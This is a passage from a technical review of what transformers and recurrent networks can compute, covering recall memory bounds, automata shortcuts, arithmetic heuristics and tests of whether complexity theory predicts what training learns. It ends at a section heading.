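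In a task with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a single layer could recall about S/32 pairs, where S is the number of entries in the state. Changing the number of weights while holding S fixed made little difference. A memory bound predicts this pattern, since it depends on the state and not on the weights. But the networks stored far less than the bound allows. Each value was one of 4,096 tokens, or 12 bits, so the state held about 0.4 bits of recalled values per entry, although each entry is a floating-point number with 16 or 32 bits. The way the networks stored pairs limited recall, and a different code could in principle fit many more pairs into the same state.

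Language models fell short of even this practical capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that overwrites old values, on ordinary text. They measured how well it predicted each token of a repeated passage, given the correct tokens before it. On passages of 2,048 tokens it was right 56% of the time, against 95.4% for a comparable transformer. At 4,096 tokens it was right about 50% of the time, barely better than without having seen the passage. After further training on copying, with a state of the same size, its accuracy at 4,096 tokens was 99.8%, so a lack of memory can't explain the original failure. The extra training also reduced its accuracy on text with no earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

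Other recall experiments show the same general pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), the state size that a gated linear-attention model needed for 90% accuracy rose with the number of pairs, while full attention was at least 99.9% accurate throughout. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports that a fixed-state model degraded beyond a limited number of pairs. A network with ample memory can also fail at recall. In the same paper, transformers trained directly on long lists did not learn the task at all, and succeeded only when training began with short lists and lengthened them in stages.

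### Why transformers escape these bounds

At every layer, a transformer keeps a key and a value for each earlier position, and later positions can attend to any of them. Unlike a fixed-size state, this key-value cache grows with the input. With 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, the cache uses about 295,000 bits per token, whereas a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits. A bound of n log2 k bits therefore rules out no algorithm, because the input remains available.

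In *Visual Autoregressive Transformers Must Use Ω(n²d) Memory*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) use the lookup problem to derive a different kind of bound for transformers. They study transformers that generate images at increasing resolution, ending with an n-by-n grid of d-dimensional vectors. If d is at least of order log n, any algorithm that computes the attention output with probability at least 9/10 must store on the order of n²d bits. This limits how far engineers can compress the cache while reproducing attention on arbitrary inputs, but a particular task may need much less of what the cache contains.

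A network that can reread its input can also use different algorithms. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string without forming a summary of it. To produce the next letter, the transformer finds where the last few letters it has written occur in the original and outputs the letter that follows them. The method fails only if the same short sequence occurs twice in the original. In a string of 300 random letters, the probability that any five-letter sequence repeats is below 1%.

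To test whether a trained transformer copied text using a five-letter lookup, the researchers planted repeated sequences in its input. Accuracy barely changed for repeats of up to four letters and began to fall at five, as expected with such a lookup. A memory bound could not have distinguished this method from copying by position, because both use the same stored letters.

A network may also store a summary even though it could reread the original. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, gave 26 language models programming tasks followed by a fixed closing text. After each model had processed the prompt, they blocked its attention to the task description and let it write the program. The strongest coding models still wrote many correct programs, so they had already moved enough information about the task to the positions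 of the closing text.

This storage was not necessary for good prediction. In a small artificial version of the task, Christensen and colleagues compared a transformer that could attend only eight tokens back with one that could attend to everything. The two had the same prediction loss. The limited transformer stored the task at the closing positions, where the researchers could edit it to install a new combination of function and language with 99% success. The unrestricted transformer succeeded in only 8% of trials once they blocked it from attending to the description, so it had been relying on rereading. Two networks can therefore perform equally well on the same data while holding the necessary information in different places.

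### Bounding what passes from prefix to suffix

To get a useful memory bound for transformers, one has to limit rereading as well as storage. The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, introduce, does this by splitting the input at an arbitrary point into a prefix and a suffix. Three functions then produce the answer:

1. One function reads only the prefix and outputs a summary of a bits.
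2. An attention function looks at each prefix token separately, together with the whole suffix, and decides whether to select it. At most b selected tokens get through.
3. A final function computes the answer from the summary, the selected tokens and the suffix.

The functions may do unlimited computation, but they must give the right answer for every split. If the attention function selects more than b tokens, the answer must still be correct whichever b of them get through. Schnabel and colleagues call a task easy if constant a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and hard otherwise.

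Looking up an item takes n bits from Alice, but in the BAPO model it takes only one selected token and no summary, because the suffix contains the position. Tracking five shuffled objects takes a seven-bit summary and no attention, by the Myhill–Nerode argument. This task is therefore easy under BAPO, even though transformers cannot do it in general if TC0 differs from NC1. The two results are compatible because BAPO measures only communication, not depth.

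In this model, Majority requires a summary of order log n bits, even if the attention function may select n^0.99 tokens. Schnabel and colleagues prove such bounds by extending the state-counting argument. They construct many prefixes that share most of their tokens, so the selected tokens can be the same for all of them. If the prefixes outnumber the possible summaries, two of them must have the same summary, even though some suffix requires different answers for them.

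Altabaa and colleagues note that nobody has proved that a BAPO can simulate a transformer or the reverse, so no theorem connects these results to transformers. Real attention heads take weighted averages, so a single head can convey the fraction of 1s in a prefix without selecting any individual token, which may be why small transformers learn majority. Attention in a transformer can also use the results of earlier layers, while BAPO's attention function operates only on raw tokens.

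Schnabel and colleagues hypothesize that trained language models can reliably pass only a small, constant amount of information between positions, far less than their vectors could hold. The hypothesis should be judged by how well it predicts the models' failures, and they say they do not know what would cause such a limit. They also prove that with written intermediate steps, a two-bit summary and three selected tokens are enough to solve any problem that a computer can solve, although the number of steps may be impractically large. Each step then needs to pass on very little information, so a bound on communication no longer restricts the task as a whole.

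### What an optimal predictor must distinguish

The Myhill–Nerode argument has a version for prediction, the task language models learn. Two prefixes belong to the same group if every possible future has the same probability after either one. In computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, these groups are the source's causal states. A left-to-right predictor that assigns the right probabilities after every prefix needs a different internal state for each causal state.

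One example is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer can't tell whether the next bit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, which are equally likely. The next bit is 0 with probability one half in both cases, but the probabilities of later bits differ, because after 01 the random bit must be followed by 0 and then 1. A predictor that merged the two cases would predict the next bit just as well but would make errors later.

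Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, take this example from a wider class, hidden Markov models. These sources move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An optimal observer keeps a belief η, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. Each token x has a matrix T^(x) whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting x. When the observer sees x, it multiplies η by T^(x) and rescales the result to sum to one.

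In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs about this source form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs, and its output closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

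A second source emits two random bits and then their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map recovered the beliefs well from all the layers together, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered beliefs correlated much more strongly with distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token. The last layer can discard them because it is used only for that prediction.

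A linear map of this sort is a probe, so it shows that the beliefs are present, but not that the network uses them or how it computed them. The belief after a long text is the starting belief times a product of matrices, one per token. Matrix multiplication is associative, like composing shuffles, so a network could multiply the matrices from left to right or in pairs by an associative scan. A probe that recovers the final belief would succeed in either case. Probes at intermediate layers might distinguish the two methods if the partial products are in a form the probes can recover.

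The beliefs need not be the most compact code for the same predictions either. Suppose a source emits runs of a's, each ending with a b, and the probability that a run reaches length t is proportional to (1 + 0.5 cos t)/2^t, with t in radians. Predicting it requires only two numbers, cos t and sin t, and each new a rotates this pair by one radian. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates the source exactly, because during a long run the probabilities in such a model settle into a cycle with a whole-number period, and the cycle here has period 2π.

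In 2025, Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Adam Shai reported that transformers and recurrent networks trained on next-token prediction can learn compact representations of this kind, smaller than the minimal classical model of the source. The Myhill–Nerode count still applies, because runs of different lengths have different futures and the pair of numbers must take a different value for each length. A vector with few dimensions can still have many states if its entries are precise enough.

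### Width as working memory

In a transformer, the width of the vectors limits how much one position can hold at a time. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, informally define a task's intermediate complexity as the smallest intermediate-layer width that lets a family of networks succeed at it. They interpret this as the working memory the task needs per token. In their experiments, they took two-layer transformers with random, frozen layers, trained only the vectors that represent input and output tokens, and compared the results with fully trained transformers.

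| Task | Width sufficient by construction | Frozen layers, width 1,024 | Frozen layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 6 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value after a marker | Twice the vocabulary | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding 10-digit numbers | A constant | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | A constant | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

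A wide random network can do all four tasks because suitable input vectors steer its activations into a small subspace where the frozen layers happen to compute the right function. Narrow networks rarely contain such a subspace. When frozen networks were used to imitate small random transformers, their error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, so this method seems to find only computations that need little width.

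The widths in the table's second column are upper bounds. Some network of that width succeeds, but a narrower one may also succeed. The widths also count numbers rather than bits. The construction for addition packs all the digits read so far into one number, which takes about 33 bits for ten digits. With less precision, the same method would need more width.

A small intermediate complexity also does not identify the method a network uses. The width of 6 for modular addition comes from running three copies of "Pizza", one of two algorithms that researchers have found in networks trained on this task. Zhong and Andreas computed two diagnostic scores for their frozen network of width 1,024, and the scores matched the other algorithm, "Clock".

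## Shortcuts that avoid the expected computation

The associative scan is an exact shortcut because it gives the right answer on every sequence in far fewer sequential steps than the left-to-right method. Other shortcuts are approximate and give the right answer only on typical or short inputs. Worst-case lower bounds apply to exact shortcuts but not to approximate ones.

### A scan for any finite automaton

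Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that the scan works for every automaton with a finite set of states Q. Besides shuffles, this covers a parity counter, a memory cell that holds the last value written to it, a walker on a line with a wall at each end, and a Rubik's Cube. They call a method a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length T. This includes some useless methods, such as a single layer with a table of every possible input sequence, so they also look for widths that grow only polynomially.

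A transformer with ⌈log2 T⌉ layers can simulate any such automaton on T inputs, by their first theorem. Its vectors have 2|Q| + 2 entries, each layer has two attention heads, and the feedforward network's width grows with |Q|². Each position starts with a list of where its input would send each state. In layer l, one head reads the position's own list, the other reads the list 2^(l−1) positions earlier, and the feedforward network composes the two. Following one object through shuffles of five places requires five states (|Q| = 5), so 7 layers and vectors of 12 entries are enough for 100 shuffles.

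The feedforward networks in this proof have one more layer than usual, so the proof doesn't quite settle whether an ordinary transformer can perform one round per layer. An ordinary transformer can do this for shuffles. A five-by-five grid can represent a shuffle of five objects, with a 1 in row i and column j if the object in place i moves to place j, and 0s elsewhere. When one shuffle follows another, an object goes from i to k if the first shuffle sends i to some j and the second sends j to k. A separate hidden unit can check each triple (i, j, k) by adding the two relevant entries, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with 0. An ordinary feedforward network with 125 hidden units can therefore compose two shuffles, and a 12-layer network has enough depth to scan 100 of them.

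### Counting instead of composing

Some automata need even less depth. One layer is enough to compute parity for inputs of any length. An attention head can give every position the same weight, which yields the average of the bits. The feedforward network can then recover the number of 1s from this average and the position, and check whether that number is odd.

Tracking the order of three shuffled objects requires two counts. Let r be the rotation that moves the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let f be the swap of places 1 and 2. Each of the six reorderings is a rotation by 1, 0 or −1 places, with or without f afterwards. For instance, rotating by 1 and then doing f leaves the object in place 1 where it was and swaps the other two.

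Doing f and then r has the same effect as doing r backwards and then f. We can therefore move every f to the end of the series, as long as we reverse each rotation that it passes. The f's then cancel in pairs, so the series is equivalent to a single rotation, followed by f if the number of f's is odd. To find that rotation, we add up the original rotations, changing the sign of each one that had an odd number of f's before it.

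The three shuffles that turned ABC into ACB at the start illustrate this:

| Shuffle | Rotation | Followed by f? | Earlier f's | Signed rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap places 1 and 2 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | 1 | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | −1 | Yes | 2 | −1 |

The signed rotations sum to −2, which is 1 modulo 3, and the three f's reduce to one. The result is a rotation by 1 followed by f. Together, these exchange places 2 and 3, turning ABC into ACB as before.

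A transformer can do this in two layers. The first counts the f's before each position and computes their parity, which determines the sign of the rotation there. The second adds up the signed rotations and reduces the total modulo 3. The network never composes two shuffles, so it does not represent the order that any stretch of the sequence produces. But its feedforward networks must give the right remainder for every possible count. With 100 shuffles, the number of f's ranges from 0 to 100 and the signed total from −100 to 100. If the network stores these remainders as a table, its width must grow with T, though its depth does not.

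### Which automata reduce to counters

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) extends this analysis by showing that a chain of simple parts can simulate any finite automaton. Each part receives the input and the states of the parts before it. In the S3 example, the first part is the parity counter and the second is the counter modulo 3, which uses the parity to choose a sign. An automaton is solvable if its chain needs only memory cells and counters modulo a prime.

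For solvable automata, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of depth O(|Q|² log |Q|) is enough for every T. The vectors and attention layers have width 2^O(|Q| log |Q|), and the feedforward networks have width |Q|^O(2^|Q|) + 2^O(|Q| log |Q|)·T. The factor T comes from the tables of remainders and would disappear if the network had periodic activation functions. These bounds cover the worst automaton of a given size, so they can be far higher than a particular automaton needs. With six states, |Q|² log2 |Q| is about 93, but S3 takes only two layers. If we ignore the constants in the O, the scan is shallower than the general construction for sequences of up to 2^93 inputs.

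S5 has no such chain. For a counter to be useful, each shuffle must change it by an amount that depends only on the shuffle and on earlier counters. With four objects, the parity of the swaps, a counter modulo 3 and two more parities are enough to track all 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 orders. With five objects, the parity of the swaps is the only possible first counter. Fixing it leaves the 60 even reorderings, a group called A5, and no counter modulo any number can distinguish between them. If the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 is true, automata that contain A5 cannot be simulated in constant depth.

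Sometimes a transformer can use fewer layers than the Krohn–Rhodes chain suggests. The chain for the walker on a line contains no groups, but the walls prevent the network from simply adding up the steps. Liu and colleagues found a two-layer construction that works for any length of line or input, using an extra operation that takes the maximum of several values. The first layer adds up the steps as if there were no walls. The second uses these totals to find the last time the walker was at a wall, and only the steps after that affect the answer.

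### Adding up the depth of the parts

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the same decomposition to sort state-tracking tasks into four levels, which correspond to ways of assigning variables in a program.

| Level | Typical assignment | Parts needed | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set x once | Flags that stay set | 0.08 |
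| Aperiodic | Overwrite x with a new value | Memory cells | 0.08 |
| Soluble (solvable) | Add 5 to x | Memory cells and counters modulo a prime | 0.76 |
| General finite | Swap x and y | Any of these, and groups such as A5 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. The medians are for problems in StateBench, a benchmark in the same work.

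If one part of the chain takes d1 layers and the next takes d2, the two together take d1 + d2, because the feedforward network between them can look up how the first part's state changes the second part's input. The proof covers transformers whose attention averages over all the positions that tie for the highest score. A memory cell takes one layer, in which a head finds the most recent write. A counter modulo a prime takes eight, so a chain of k parts that includes r counters takes k + 7r layers.

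This gives 16 layers for S3 and 32 for four objects. The same S3 method took two layers earlier because its feedforward networks could grow with the input, whereas here a single network of fixed size has to work at every length. It can't hold a table of all possible counts, so it uses most of its layers to calculate remainders. A scan with one round per layer also takes 16 layers for 65,536 shuffles, so the constant-depth method saves no layers on inputs of that length or shorter. Both counts are upper bounds that a better construction might lower.

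If TC0 differs from NC1, these transformers can solve exactly the first three levels. The result depends on the details of the arithmetic. With ordinary softmax attention and a fixed number of bits, transformers can solve only the r-trivial level under the arithmetic the proof assumes, but they can solve some aperiodic tasks if rounding is done another way. It is still unknown what softmax attention can do with order log n bits.

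Rounding can let a model do something that is provably impossible in exact arithmetic. An earlier theorem, which assumed exact arithmetic, showed that Gated DeltaNet, a variant of the DeltaNet model from the recall experiments, cannot tell whether a run of identical symbols has even length if its updates have no negative eigenvalues. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* gives a counterexample in which the model rounds numbers to multiples of 1/25. The update for the repeated symbol turns the pair (9, 8)/25 into (10, 7)/25, and applying it again turns the pair back, so the state alternates indefinitely. In exact arithmetic, applying this update twice is the same as applying it once, so the state would stop changing after the first symbol.

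### What transformers learned from examples

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training transformers similar to GPT-2 on 19 automata. The networks had 1 to 16 layers, vectors of width 512 and eight attention heads. They received random sequences of 100 inputs and had to give the state after each input. Training used at most a few million of the more than 10^30 possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorised the answers.

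On every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same kind. The typical run was often much worse. For example, the best eight-layer network for parity reached 99.7%, and the median was 84.9%.

Groups in which the order of the actions matters generally needed more layers. The results for S5 can be compared with what the two obvious methods would achieve at one composition or one round per layer, ignoring lucky guesses:

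| Layers | Left to right | Associative scan | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 5% | 16% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 7% | 64% | 28.4% |
| 7 | 8% | 100% | 32.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 100% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 94.8% |
| 13 | 14% | 100% | 99.3% |

The 13-layer network can't have composed the shuffles from left to right, even with lookup tables, because each layer would have needed a table of about 2 billion entries. At six and seven layers, the networks did much worse than the scan would have. They may have needed more than one layer per round or used a different method.

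Solvable groups did not consistently need fewer layers than non-solvable ones to reach 99% accuracy. A5 needed 7 layers, but A4, the even reorderings of four objects, needed 10, even though A4 is solvable and is contained in A5. S4 and S5 both needed 13. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier to learn because each correct state gives the network more information. The theorem about constant depth concerns how the required depth grows with sequence length T, which an experiment at a single length cannot measure.

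Training also failed to find the shallowest solutions. Two layers with sufficiently wide feedforward networks are enough to implement the method with two counts, but on S3 the best two-layer network got 27.2% of states right, while the best five-layer network got 100%. So even if a network needs five layers to learn a task, some algorithm for the task may need fewer.

Liu and colleagues also looked at attention patterns in a four-layer network for the walker on a line. A head in the first layer spread its attention evenly, as adding up steps requires, and heads in the last layer concentrated on the positions where the walker was at a wall. This matches their two-layer construction, but they don't claim that the network implements it.

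### When an exact method is only partly learned

Unlike the scan, the counting method relies on tables that have to cover every count, and a network can learn only the entries that its training data uses. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute parity on strings of 40 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then changing the proportion of 1s. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half. When they varied the number of 1s directly, the networks did worse on counts that were less common in training.

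If 90% of the bits are 1s, a string of 40 bits contains 36 1s on average. Only about one in 11 million training strings has 36 or more 1s, and training used at most 5 million strings, so most networks would never have been trained on such a string.

The networks made more errors on low counts than on high ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because low counts usually occur near the start of a training string, so the networks learned to associate them with early positions. Consistent with this, accuracy on low counts improved considerably when the researchers randomly shifted the position numbers during training.

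Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Random shifts reduced this drop too, but did not eliminate it. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate in all of these tests. Its state needs only two values to compute parity, and both are common in training.

Transformers could match this when Liu and colleagues trained them to output the state after every input and also biased their attention towards recent positions. Outputting the state did not help with longer strings on its own, because a network can ignore its earlier outputs and keep using its parallel method. With both changes, the number of sequential steps again grows with T, so the shortcut's advantage is lost.

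*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports similar failures on a larger scale, using StateBench. The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested on up to 64,000. Transformers learned StateBench's two easiest levels at the training lengths. Without position encodings they failed on anything longer, and with a common type of encoding they worked up to roughly ten times the training length. Gated DeltaNet models were perfect up to 64,000 assignments on the first three levels.

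The transformers did not fully learn general finite problems even at the training lengths, which seems to conflict with the success on S5. However, Liu and colleagues gave their networks the correct state after every input, whereas StateBench gives only the final values. When Liu and colleagues hid a large enough share of the intermediate states, their transformers also failed to learn S5 well. The lack of intermediate states may therefore explain much of the difference in results, although the models and tasks differ too.

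### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

An approximate shortcut need not resemble any exact method. When the inputs have a limited size, a network can combine many rules that each apply to some of the inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They examined four models without training them further on arithmetic, focusing on Llama3-8B, which represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

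Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The feedforward networks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. A linear probe could read the correct answer at the last position only from layer 16 onwards. When the researchers kept only the selected heads and feedforward networks and replaced everything else with average activations, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer.

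They then examined individual neurons. A neuron in a feedforward network is active on certain inputs, where it adds a fixed vector to the output that raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for nearly all of the performance. Many of these were active on inputs that fit a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 was active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others were active when one of the operands was even or fell within a certain range.

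An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such rule. A match required more than 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron and those the rule covers. The researchers wrote the list of rules themselves after looking at the activation patterns, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

To test whether the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts that the rule covers, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall further because several rules support each answer. In a second test, switching off neurons whose rules apply to a given prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off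 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. The evidence against a full table is good, because there are 501,501 additions of two whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, and a few thousand neurons can't store a separate answer to each.

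The contrast with an algorithm is less clear, because narrow rules can combine into an exact method. Suppose one rule establishes that the answer to 226 – 68 lies between 150 and 179, and others give its remainders when divided by 2, 3 and 5. Only 158 satisfies all of them, since no two numbers in a run of 30 have the same three remainders. With enough ranges, such rules would be right on every problem up to 1,000. The learned method is approximate because its rules are unreliable. The researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

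Complexity theory could not have predicted this result, because both column addition and a collection of rules fit easily within the model's depth. The result may also depend on how the model divides numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues note that column addition works on single digits, and that a model with one token per digit might learn a method closer to column addition.

### Othello and multi-step problems

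A collection of rules can sometimes be a good substitute for an algorithm. In 2024, researchers reported that OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, also relies on many separate heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues say that heuristics can be fully adequate for this task, whereas no arithmetic heuristic is likely to hold for all possible results.

The rules of Othello support this. A move is legal if, in some direction from the empty square, there is an unbroken line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own discs at the end. An eight-by-eight board has 1,036 such patterns, counting every square, direction and length of line. A network that already represented the board could check them all in parallel without error. Working out the board from the list of moves is harder, since each move can turn over discs that later moves turn back.

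*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) suggested that language models solve multi-step tasks such as multiplying long numbers by matching parts of the calculation to patterns from training. The number of possible cases grows quickly with the number of steps, which limits how long these parts can be. In the shuffle puzzle, there are 6^8, or about 1.7 million, series of eight shuffles of three objects. A million random training sequences of 100 shuffles contain 93 million stretches of that length, so each series would occur about 55 times on average. But there are about 3.7 × 10^15 series of 20 shuffles, and almost none of them would occur. To handle longer series, the network needs to combine the short stretches it has matched, and if it does so exactly, the result is again an exact shortcut.

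StateBench offers newer evidence from multi-step problems written in six formats with the same underlying structure, including program code, spreadsheet instructions and magic numbers hidden in ordinary text. On the easiest level, small pretrained models were nearly perfect in the magic-number format but close to chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet instructions. Models with 7 billion parameters also did better on long problems in the magic-number format. A general procedure for tracking assignments would work equally well in every format, once the model had read the problem correctly. The results therefore suggest that the models use methods specific to particular formats, though a failure to parse the less familiar formats would produce the same results.

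Four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic levels. On the harder soluble and general finite levels, their accuracy fell to chance as the problems reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These two levels have almost the same sensitivity, so a model that misses even a few steps is likely to be wrong on either. On the easier levels, a model can miss most steps and still be right, because later assignments overwrite earlier ones. If transformers' theoretical depth limit were the cause of the failures, soluble problems should have been easier than general finite ones.

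### Observations that separate the two kinds

A high score on a random test set is weak evidence of which kind of shortcut a network uses. Liu and colleagues evaluated each network on 2,048 sequences. A test set of that many random 40-bit strings has about a 0.02% chance of containing any string with 36 or more 1s. A network that computed parity correctly except on those strings would almost certainly still get a perfect score.

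A better test keeps the length and appearance of the inputs the same and changes only a quantity that a candidate method has to compute. For three shuffled objects, that quantity is the signed total of the rotations. In 100 random shuffles its standard deviation is about 8, so totals near 100 never occur in training. A sequence of 100 shuffles has a signed total of 100 if the rotation at each step is 1 when the number of earlier f's is even and −1 when it is odd. Whether f follows each rotation can be decided at random, so the sequence has about 50 f's and still looks like an ordinary mixture of shuffles.

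A network that counts with an incomplete table should fail on these sequences. A network that scans should succeed, because every partial product is one of the six reorderings that appeared throughout training. A network with a complete set of counters could also succeed, so distinguishing it from one that scans requires looking at the activations. Longer inputs are less informative, because unfamiliar positions can cause either method to fail.

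A natural way to test whether a network uses a collection of rules is to remove one part of the network and see which inputs it then gets wrong, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Errors limited to certain inputs do not rule out an exact algorithm, because removing the carrying step from column addition would harm only the sums that involve a carry. But the pattern of errors should differ. Carrying works the same way for 17 + 25 and 617 + 325, so losing it should affect small and large numbers alike, whereas losing a rule for results between 150 and 180 should leave other ranges intact.

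Whether the method is exact on a limited range can be tested separately by having the model attempt all 501,501 additions. A perfect score would prove the method exact up to 1,000, but it would not show which method the model uses, since a table, a complete set of rules and column addition would all pass.

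## Whether complexity predicts what training finds

Two layers are enough to track three shuffled objects, but the two-layer networks that Liu and colleagues trained did not learn to do it. A solution can exist without training finding it. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on the examples. If all the weight settings around a correct solution have high loss, nothing leads gradient descent towards it. Enough data does not guarantee that training will find the solution either. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) bounds how many examples are needed to distinguish an accurate hard-attention transformer from inaccurate ones, but does not address the problem of finding it.

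### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues tested how well complexity predicts what transformers learn. They used each of seven theories to predict whether tasks would be "easy" or "hard", covering up to 19 tasks per theory, and compared the predictions with three sets of experiments.

Three of the seven theories are TC0, MPC and BAPO. Two more, star-free languages and AC0, model transformers with hard attention. A star-free language can depend on the order of events but not on whether a count is odd or even. AC0 is TC0 without threshold gates. The remaining two are C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, and average sensitivity, which measures how much a function's output depends on individual input bits.

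The tasks include checking whether all bits are 1, checking whether any bit is 1, computing majority and parity, and reading the symbol at a given position ("index"). Others combine two or three bits, either at positions named in the input or at fixed positions that the network must learn. The rest are binary addition, nested brackets, k-hop lookup with one to three hops, and three questions about graphs.

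In the first experiment, the researchers trained four-layer transformers from scratch on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. For each task and size, they used five training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random starts for each. A task counted as easy if at least one of the 25 runs at size 256 scored 90%, on a scale where 0% is the score of the best constant answer. The second experiment trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them up to 256, using three network sizes and nine ways of encoding positions. The third tested five pretrained language models, released between 2024 and March 2026, without letting them write out any reasoning.

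| Theory | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

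Sensitivity has smaller totals because it applies only to functions of uniformly random bits. Its predictions were correct 6 times out of 9, a higher rate than TC0's 10 out of 19. The last row is a baseline, the score from labeling every task hard. Because most of the tasks were hard, this baseline beat TC0 and MPC in all three experiments, and it beat every theory on the pretrained models.

The pretrained models reliably solved only two kinds of task, checking whether every bit is 1 and checking whether a graph contains a given edge. They failed on majority and index at larger sizes. Small transformers trained on the tasks learned majority and index but failed on the edge task. GPT-5, one of the pretrained models, solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested when it could reason in writing. None of the seven theories covers written reasoning, because they all concern a single forward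 pass.

### Why "hard" predictions did better

In the first experiment, 34 of the theories' 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of their 83 "easy" ones. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the difference to the basis for the predictions. Some "easy" predictions are based on a hand-designed construction that training may not find. Others are based only on an upper bound such as TC0, and a task within that bound may still be impossible. A "hard" prediction also comes true if the network fails for any reason, whereas an "easy" one comes true only if the architecture, data and training are all adequate.

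The high rate for "hard" predictions also depends a lot on the choice of tasks. All the theories that apply agree on seven of the 19 tasks, five easy and two hard, and their predictions matched the results of the first experiment on all seven. On the other 12 tasks, 79% of the "hard" predictions were right (22 of 28), but nine of those tasks were hard for the networks, so random "hard" predictions would have been right 75% of the time. The "easy" predictions on these tasks were right 28% of the time, compared with 25% for random ones. The theories together therefore predicted little better than chance on the tasks where they disagreed. Even C-RASP got nine of the 12 right, the same number as predicting that all of them were hard would have.

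The two tasks that every applicable theory predicted would be hard were deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, with or without regard to the direction of the edges. The networks failed at both, even on graphs with eight points. Most of the theories predict difficulty only for large enough graphs, so the predictions were correct but do not explain a failure at this size.

### Parity and sensitive functions

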